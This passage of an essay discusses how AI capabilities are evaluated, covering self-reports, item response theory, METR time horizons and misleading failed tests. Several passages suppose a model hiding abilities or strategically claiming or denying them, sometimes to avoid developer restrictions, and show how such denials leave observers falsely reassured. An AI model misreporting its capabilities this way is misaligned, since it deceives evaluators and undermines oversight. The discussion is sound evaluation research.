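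GPT-4o, a model from 2024, filled both roles, and 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online. It also failed a simple exercise in which it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", because it didn't replace "dog".

None of these results depends on trusting the scientist. A proposal that overestimates the subject leads to a failed trial, which costs ten cents. A proposal is also not quite a self-report, since the scientist doesn't have to claim that the subject will succeed.

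The scoring does require trust, because GPT-4o judges the subject's work when a task has no single correct answer. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the scorer finds, and 1 is perfect. But the scorer was slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where evaluators probably need it most. The paper presents one geometry task as a surprising success, but on a natural reading, the task's front view shows an object 7 units tall and its side view shows one 5 units tall, so no object could fit both.

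The procedure also can't show that a list of abilities is complete. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, many of them more unusual. A model hiding an ability could avoid proposing tasks that would reveal it, which is one reason to use several scientists.

### "Now I can go on"

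Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) questions the common assumption that "I can" reports something the speaker finds in her own mind. In section 151, A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B tries to work out the rule. Suddenly B says, "Now I can go on." He may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, simply recognised the series, or had a feeling that it's easy. He may go on correctly to 41 in each case, but no single experience is common to all of them. And none of these experiences guarantees that he can go on, because a formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it.

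Wittgenstein returns to the example in sections 179 to 184. Thinking of the formula entitles B to his remark only in suitable circumstances, for instance if he has learned algebra and used such formulas before. But B isn't describing those circumstances or predicting his success from evidence about himself. Wittgenstein suggests calling the remark a "signal", and says it would be misleading to call it a description of a mental state. We judge whether B used the signal correctly by what he does next. Similarly, someone trying to remember a tune may say "Now I know it!" and then sing it, though the whole tune can hardly have run through her head in that instant.

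This weakens one argument against models' self-reports. If people can properly say "I can" without inspecting an inner state, a model's "I can" isn't worthless just because the model may be unable to inspect itself. But we accept B's signal because people with his training who say such things usually go on correctly. We would need to know that the same is true of the model before accepting its report.

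Wittgenstein also asks what we should say if B announces that he can go on, then hesitates and gets stuck. Was B wrong, or was he able to go on then but not now? Wittgenstein answers that we say different things in different cases. If the telephone rang and made B forget the formula, it's natural to say that he could have gone on. If he had only a vague feeling of confidence, he was probably wrong. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man says he can lift a weight, tries, and fails. If he hurt his back between speaking and trying, he might reasonably insist that what he said was true.

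The distinction between general and specific ability explains some of these cases. A tennis player whose racquet breaks just after she says "I can serve" keeps the general ability, which may be all she was claiming. Fewer changes of this kind can explain a language model's failure. Its parameters normally stay the same between the claim and the attempt, so it can't get out of practice. But its search tool may stop working, or the conversation may grow so long that the software drops the beginning. Even if nothing changes, a model that succeeds nine times in ten will sometimes fail straight after a justified "I can".

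### Where the wording comes from

A model learns most of its language from text that people wrote before it existed. That text describes older chatbots, so a new model may repeat the claim that language models can't multiply long numbers even if it can. Lu and colleagues met the same limit when GPT-4o proposed tests for another model, Llama 3-8B. GPT-4o's knowledge ended in October 2023, before the version of Llama they tested came out in July 2024, so GPT-4o had to discover Llama's failures by testing.

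Other wording comes from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in the training text of two families of small models. "As an AI language model" never appeared in one general collection of 383 billion tokens. It appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in another, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. "I don't have access", a common opening for a chatbot's disclaimer, was about seven times as frequent in those dialogues as in the second general collection, while "I don't have time" was less frequent. Developers chose these dialogues, so a model may produce the disclaimer because they included it, regardless of what the model can do.

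A model's claims about itself can also depend on the prompt. Many products begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user doesn't see. A model whose system prompt describes it as an expert mathematician may claim skills that it lacks. Šekrst found a similar effect with questions about inner life. A fine-tuned model denied having one in 58.8% of its answers to plain questions, and in 92.0% when the prompt first stated that it had none. When asked directly whether it was conscious, it answered no 23 times out of 25, but only 6 times out of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. These results show how much an answer can depend on the wording of the question, but the model had only about a billion parameters and the questions weren't about ability, so these rates are weak evidence about a large model's claims to be able to multiply.

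A system's statements about its abilities can also serve a goal. In one common kind of fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If they prefer confident answers and don't check them, the model will learn to claim competence whether or not it has it. The favourable bias that Blandfort and Pawar found is consistent with this. A system that plans ahead might also claim an ability in order to be given a task, or deny one because its developer restricts models with that ability. These errors are harder to correct than a habit of speech, because they may depend on who is asking and what will happen as a result of the answer.

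Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" that follows from this. If developers train a model to claim something about itself, deny it or express uncertainty about it, what the model then says about it becomes suspect. This is a serious problem for statements that nobody else can check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the human example of "Cilantro tastes like soap to me". We believe the speaker because we trust a long-standing link between how things taste to people and what they say about it. For most abilities, people can avoid the trap by giving the model the task and checking the result.

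### Reputation and responsibility

A carpenter who says she can build a staircase and then can't will lose customers, so she has a reason not to exaggerate. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable they are. A model learns the phrase "I can" from people who had a reputation to lose, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes what it inherits as "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing".

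Some philosophers conclude that a model's output isn't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire but doesn't understand what would follow from it, such as grabbing a favourite toy and running. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't assert anything because they can't be held responsible for their output. On their view, a machine's "assertion" justifies a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also deny that current language models can assert things, because the people who interact with a model can't sanction it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma in which either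 chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

These arguments may be right about assertion, but they don't show that a model's words can't be evidence. A thermometer's readings are evidence, even though it takes no responsibility for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and a stranger, Evelyn, overhears. Your friend has assured only you, yet Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to believe it.

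Responsibility still matters indirectly, because it encourages speakers to be careful. A developer can take some responsibility by publishing a claim about its model and accepting the consequences if the claim is false. But then we are taking the developer's word rather than the system's, and we should ask how the developer knows the claim is true.

People also give other signs of whether they are reliable. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be competent and give some detectable sign of it. A carpenter, for example, can show photographs of earlier staircases. Fluent writing is a weak sign of competence in a language model, because the model can write just as fluently about tasks it can't do. Even a source that is reliable on average may fail to recognise its limits in a particular case.

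### How much "I can" is worth

Šekrst proposes that a report is testimony about a state only if that state helped to produce the report. If you hear a recording of someone saying it's raining, you learn nothing about today's weather, because today's weather had no influence on the words. A natural test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been.

A model's claim to have an ability can be evidence of that ability even if the ability didn't cause the claim. Suppose that training on a lot of arithmetic makes a model both better at multiplying and more likely to claim that it can multiply. The ability doesn't cause the claim, but the two tend to occur together, so the claim is some evidence of the ability.

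To see how strong such evidence can be, suppose a system says "I can" in 90% of cases where it can do a task and in 70% of cases where it can't. An observer gives it a 50% chance of being able to do a new task. These invented figures are easiest to follow with 200 tasks, of which the system can do half:

| | Says "I can" | Says "I cannot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do | 90 | 10 | 100 |
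| Tasks it cannot do | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Share it can do | 56% | 25% | 50% |

Of the 160 tasks that the system claims to be able to do, it can do 90, or about 56%. Of the 40 that it says it can't do, it can do 10, or 25%. The same calculation in odds is:

odds after the report = odds before × Pr(report | can) ÷ Pr(report | cannot)

"I can" multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. "I cannot" multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third.

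The denial is more informative because this system overclaims. It says "I can" to most questions, so another "I can" adds little evidence, whereas "I cannot" is unusual and is three times as likely when it's true as when it's false. The two resulting estimates, weighted by how often each answer occurs, must average to the original 50%. Since claims are four times as common as denials here, a claim raises the estimate by only a quarter as much as a denial lowers it, about 6 percentage points compared with 25.

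A weak claim also barely raises the observer's estimate when the ability seemed unlikely to begin with. If she had started at 5%, hearing "I can" would have raised her estimate only to about 6%. Asking again doesn't help much either. Ten independent claims of this strength would raise an estimate of 50% to about 92%, but ten answers from one model aren't independent, because the same habit probably produced them all.

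Denials lose their value as evidence if something other than inability causes them. Suppose a developer trains the system to answer "I cannot" to 95% of questions about hacking, whether or not it can do the task. The denial is then equally likely in both cases, so an estimate of 50% that the system can do the task stays at 50%. Šekrst similarly concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim of it.

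Strategic denials can leave an observer worse informed than no report at all. Suppose the system hides its abilities, and says "I cannot" for 60% of the tasks it can do but only 30% of those it can't. A denial should then raise the estimated probability that it can do the task from 50% to 67%. An observer who still used the figures in the table would lower the estimate to 25%, and become more confident that the system was harmless when she should have become more worried.

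### The error rate behind a report

To use any of these calculations, the observer needs to know how often the system's claims are false. She can't get this from the system's own account of its accuracy, since that would be another self-report with an unknown error rate. She has to ask the system about many tasks, run them, and compare its answers with the results, as in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

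If "establishing" an ability means becoming at least 95% sure of it, an observer who starts at 50% needs a report that multiplies the odds by 19. A system that says "I can" for 90% of the tasks it can do would therefore have to say it for fewer than about 4.7% of those it can't. Even if the observer never saw a false claim, she would need about 62 tasks that the system can't do before she could be 95% confident that the rate was that low. She might have to repeat the test for a new version of the model, because further training can change both its abilities and what it says about them.

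If an observer has tested a system on some tasks and knows how often its reports about them were wrong, its report can support a claim about a task that nobody has tried. The new task has to be similar to the ones she tested, and the system must have no more reason to mislead her about it. We check a thermometer at known temperatures and then trust it at others, but one that is accurate between 0 and 100 degrees may be badly wrong at 500. Reports would be most useful for weeks-long projects and dangerous tasks, but these are often very unlike the tasks she tested.

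## How an untried ability is inferred from other tests

An evaluator who can't run a task, and doesn't trust the system's self-report about it, can still estimate the system's ability from how it did on other tasks. Teachers do this when they move a pupil into a harder class because of her marks in an easier one. People who evaluate AI systems have adapted a mathematical version of this inference from educational testing.

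### Difficulty and ability on one scale

Item response theory gives each task a difficulty *b* and each test-taker an ability θ, measured on the same scale. The chance of success is

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Suppose *a* = 1 and a model has an ability of 1. Its chance of success is 73% on a task of difficulty 0 and 12% on a task of difficulty 3.

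Testers infer θ and *b* by giving many tasks to many test-takers and finding the values that best fit the whole pattern of successes and failures. They can then use the formula to predict how a test-taker will do on a task it has never attempted. For example, if other models' results put the difficulty of multiplying 12-digit numbers at 3, a tester can predict that a model with an ability of 1 will get about one product in eight right.

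This works only if at least one test-taker has attempted the task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that most versions of the theory cannot predict results on new items. These versions estimate an item's difficulty from its results, and a new item has none. The difficulty of a task that no system has tried must be estimated another way.

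The model's θ must also apply to the new task. It may not apply if the new task requires something the old ones didn't, such as reading a diagram, or if the model did well on the old tasks for reasons that won't help with the new one. Hernández-Orallo describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. A person with that score can probably learn a card game or follow a recipe, but the program could do neither because Sanghi and Dowe had written it for particular kinds of question they had seen beforehand. Psychologists worked out which abilities each test item measures by studying humans, so the same items may not measure the same abilities in a machine.

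### Predicting success from an ability profile

Hernández-Orallo's distinction between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation depends on this kind of inference. In task-oriented evaluation, people care about the task itself, and the score is the result they want. In ability-oriented evaluation, tasks are only instruments for measuring an ability, which is a construct researchers propose to explain why a system does well on a range of tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. Meertens and colleagues similarly define abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning that one ability can result in many kinds of success. If so, tests of some kinds of success should be evidence about the others.

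In 2016 Hernández-Orallo thought that ability-oriented evaluation of AI had barely begun. He also worked with Zhou and other researchers on a method for doing it. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences, each running from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rates each question on every scale, so its difficulties are rated before anyone tries to answer it. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability of 2 on the second scale is below the demand of 4.

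Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a statistical program to predict success from a question's ratings and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model solved received a higher prediction than one it failed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they also trained a language model to predict success directly from the question's text.

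| Questions to predict | AUROC using the ratings | AUROC using the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A model's average score would do no better than 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of being solved. The ratings are therefore useful even for unfamiliar benchmarks, but they leave much uncertainty about any one question. They better predict how many questions in a large group a model will solve, since the predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates.

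The predictions worsened most for models trained to reason. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that their collection had too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. It also had few tasks that require acting over many steps. These gaps are serious because people mostly want predictions about the strongest systems and the tasks that are hardest to test.

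Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same method, reports that it predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the collection correctly, and always predicting success would therefore have been right about 71% of the time.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method, which has three steps:

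1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where there are no usable times, METR relies on an estimate.
2. The AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure, with cheating counted as failure.
3. A computer fits a curve to the agent's success rates:

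Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope of the curve. This is the formula from item response theory with log *t* as the difficulty and log *h* as the ability. But METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, so if it knows that time, it can make a prediction about a task that no AI system has attempted.

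On the original set of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the method's main developers admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

An agent's horizon is much shorter if the required success rate is higher. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.6, which gives these estimates:

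| Time the task takes a skilled person | Estimated chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

With this slope, halving a task's length raises the odds of success by only about half. Getting from even odds to four to one, an 80% chance, takes a little more than three halvings, so the task has to be about a tenth as long. A steeper curve would bring the 50% and 80% horizons closer together.

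The slope depends heavily on very easy tasks. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The curve has only two adjustable parameters and predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When an AI system fails a few of them, the best fit is a shallow curve, which also declines slowly among the long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

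A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a certain length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only that a new task takes a person two hours can reasonably give GPT-5 even odds. But for most such tasks the true chance may be close to 0 or 1, and a few attempts would probably show which.

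METR has also tested its predictions by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the others, and comparing the predictions with the results on the missing family. A simplified method that gave every AI model the same slope was the most accurate. This suggests that METR has too little data to estimate each model's slope well, which is another reason not to rely on exact 80% horizons.

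### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the enlarged set has 228 tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours.

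To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. There are few tasks that a very capable model usually fails. If it solved every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. If it failed only a few, the horizon could be calculated but would depend largely on the assumed shape of the curve. The same assumption produces the 17% chance in the table above that Opus 4.6 would complete a month-long task, although nobody has tested it on anything close to that length.

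A few unusual tasks can also change the result. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. The problem also affects shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the task set for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for models in 2025.

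The human times are uncertain as well. METR thinks about 80% of its estimates for tasks without measured times are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take four. The times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, probably because the agents didn't know the code either.

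The time a task takes people is a reasonable guide to its difficulty only among similar tasks. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Even within software, agents do worse on "messy" tasks, such as those in a changing environment. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most months-long projects require people to work with others. A time horizon is therefore decent evidence about an untried software task that has clear instructions and takes a few hours, but much weaker evidence about a month-long project in a company.

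### Inference from component skills

Another approach is to divide a task into parts and test each one. A model that can multiply single digits, carry and add seems to have everything it needs to multiply two 12-digit numbers. This inference often fails because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each of the 144 single-digit products right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get them all right only about 24% of the time. At 99.9% per product, the figure is 87%. Mistakes in the additions would lower both figures. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by rating the volume of a question separately from the reasoning it requires.

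The parts can also interfere with each other. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, researchers at Baidu studied a partly trained model that could solve almost no problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They sorted the problems by the operations needed to solve them, such as counting, comparing and keeping track of constraints. On several combinations of operations, the model did worse than expected from its results on pairs of those operations. An estimate based only on the parts, or even the pairs, would have been too high.

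The researchers then trained the model on examples that matched its weakest combinations. The share of 2026 competition problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from zero to 26.67%. This supports their diagnosis, though the extra training may also have taught the model other things. Tests used to infer an untried ability should therefore include tasks that combine the components in some of the ways the real task does.

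### Evidence from inside the system

People can sometimes work out how a simple program will perform by analysing its code instead of testing it, which Hernández-Orallo calls white-box evaluation. For example, a mathematician can prove that a program for noughts and crosses will never lose, even if it has not yet played a game. Hernández-Orallo notes that this becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more complicated. Nobody can work out a language model's abilities from its billions of parameters the way a programmer can work out what a short program does by reading it.

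Researchers can still look for more limited evidence. Malik and colleagues' recent classifier, for instance, did much better than guessing at predicting the correct answers from the uncompressed model's internal states, which is evidence that those states contain information about the answers. A result like this could suggest an ability that a model's own answers don't show, for example because the model has trouble with the answer format.

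But the model may not be able to use information that a classifier can find. The classifier may also have learned to do part of the task itself, since Malik and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers. Understanding the mechanism better would help, but it might not settle an untried case either. Suppose researchers found the part of a model that carries digits when it adds five-digit numbers. They would have some reason to expect the model to add longer numbers, but the mechanism might fail at 12 digits.

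### Whether success at the task itself is necessary

Testing a general ability, such as multiplying 12-digit numbers, involves inferring success on untried problems from success on similar ones. Fifty correct products are good evidence about the many pairs of numbers that nobody has tried. Some people would credit a system with an ability only after it has succeeded at the task in question. If each pair counts as a separate task, a success with one shows nothing about any other, and nobody could ever be justified in saying that a model can multiply 12-digit numbers in general. An evaluator who instead treats all these multiplications as one task already accepts the inference from similar problems, so she can't reject a prediction merely because the model has never attempted the exact task, and has to ask whether the tested tasks are similar enough.

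This inference still requires some success. If a model has failed every task it has attempted, the best-fitting θ in item response theory has no lower limit, and the predicted chance of success on any other task is zero. If it has attempted nothing, there are no results from which to estimate θ. The success can be that of another copy of the model, since a copy with the same parameters should perform equally well under the same conditions. Evidence from inside a language model doesn't remove the requirement, because researchers learn what its internal states indicate by comparing them with correct answers. The proof about noughts and crosses comes closest to an exception, but even there we expect the program to play as the proof predicts because computers have a long record of carrying out instructions correctly.

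An evaluator can infer an untested ability more confidently when the new task falls between tested ones than when it lies beyond them. If a model reliably multiplies 11-digit and 13-digit numbers, she can be confident without further testing that it can multiply 12-digit ones. She should be much less confident if it has only multiplied shorter numbers, because a model can multiply short numbers perfectly and fail on long ones, as R1 did.

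## What a failed test shows

A model can fail at something it is able to do. DeepSeek's R1 almost always failed to multiply numbers with more than twelve digits. The natural explanation is that it couldn't, but it may instead have been unlucky, or lacked the tools, memory or time it needed. The scoring may have rejected a correct answer, or the model may never have tried. To conclude that the ability is missing, a tester has to show that all these other explanations are unlikely.

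### Failing by chance

A model can fail through bad luck, as a good golfer can miss an easy putt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has about a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures do very little to distinguish it from a model that never succeeds.

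A tester can turn this formula into an upper limit by asking which success rates would make the run of failures surprising. With the usual 5% standard, she sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

Upper limit on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failures in a row | Success rate that remains possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

R1 made 240 attempts at each length, so bad luck can't explain its near-total failure on the longest numbers. Few testers can run that many attempts at a harder task. With fewer attempts, they can't rule out a low success rate, which may still matter to someone who can keep trying.

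The limits in the table apply to repeated attempts at one task under the same conditions. Ten failures on ten different tasks limit only the average success rate across those tasks, and the model may still be quite good at one of them.

### The same model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave two sets of results for one model, run on the same games with two harnesses.

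The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
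| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

An earlier experiment, described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), helps to explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol played with the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol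 also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' low scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion and show a larger difference.

Astra's missing 37 points on the Standard harness are therefore poor evidence that it can't work out unfamiliar games. They may be good evidence that it is much worse at playing from its own notes than with its memory intact. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what is worth writing down.

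Mixing up harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better, but part of the apparent improvement came from the harness.

A score alone would not have revealed any of this. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had both scored below 0.5%. OpenAI says that analysis prompted it to examine how Sol was failing.

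### Running out of money

Some failures show only that the test ended too soon. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures, nearly all posed by Paul Erdős and all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget.

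In one of these "failures", Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1931, at a cost of $405. Epoch had charged Astra's work during the benchmark run at an older model's lower prices, so Astra could spend more than intended. Epoch later recalculated the costs and didn't count the result. Excluding it was fair to the other models, but it isn't evidence that Astra couldn't solve the problem.

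Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model resolved five of the 68:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Chance and budget both affected the results on Problems 548 and 571. Astra failed each problem twice, and its one success cost more than the benchmark allows. All these attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

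Astra also failed in all 172 of its completed attempts at 56 other problems. That is only about three attempts per problem, and three failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%. Pooling the 172 failures would give a limit below 2%, but this would be misleading because Epoch had already set aside the problems Astra solved. At $300 an attempt, it would cost about $90,000 to show that Astra's success rate on just one problem was below 1%.

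The same caution applies to the models that scored zero, because a model could fail all 68 conjectures and still have an average success rate of about 4%, which is higher than Astra's score of 3%. Problems 74 and 126 are better evidence that Astra is ahead, because it solved them every time and the others failed in their one attempt.

A model may also find a correct argument and fail to put it into Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane. The proof was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result missing from Lean's library. Some of the 68 conjectures may even be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. If so, nobody could pass those items, and failing them would show nothing about the solver.

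These results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Something similar had happened with an earlier Epoch benchmark of unsolved problems. *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, also from Epoch AI, reports that two people first got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of the problems, and that Epoch then found three other models could solve it at least some of the time in its own harness. The lack of any earlier AI solution had therefore been weak evidence about what models of that generation could do.

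### Conclusions about "AI" from older models

Published failures often come from models that were not the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest publicly available at the time of the test, using an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

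The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a test date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was about a third as large, at 3.52 points.

The papers also give little information about elicitation. Of those with full text available and a model that could reason before answering, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Carro and colleagues recommend that evaluators report much more, including how they accessed the model and how many tokens or queries they allowed. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" in general. In their invented example, a study tests a small, older model without tools, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

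The audit doesn't show that testing a better model would change any particular result. Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but their data didn't confirm this. The lag is a reason to read "AI cannot" as "this model did not", and to look for a newer test before relying on the claim.

### Correct answers that count as failures

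SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%).

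In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. For example, the original fix for one problem dealt with three faults and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

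OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. Many of the remaining failures may therefore be due to flaws in the tests rather than the models.

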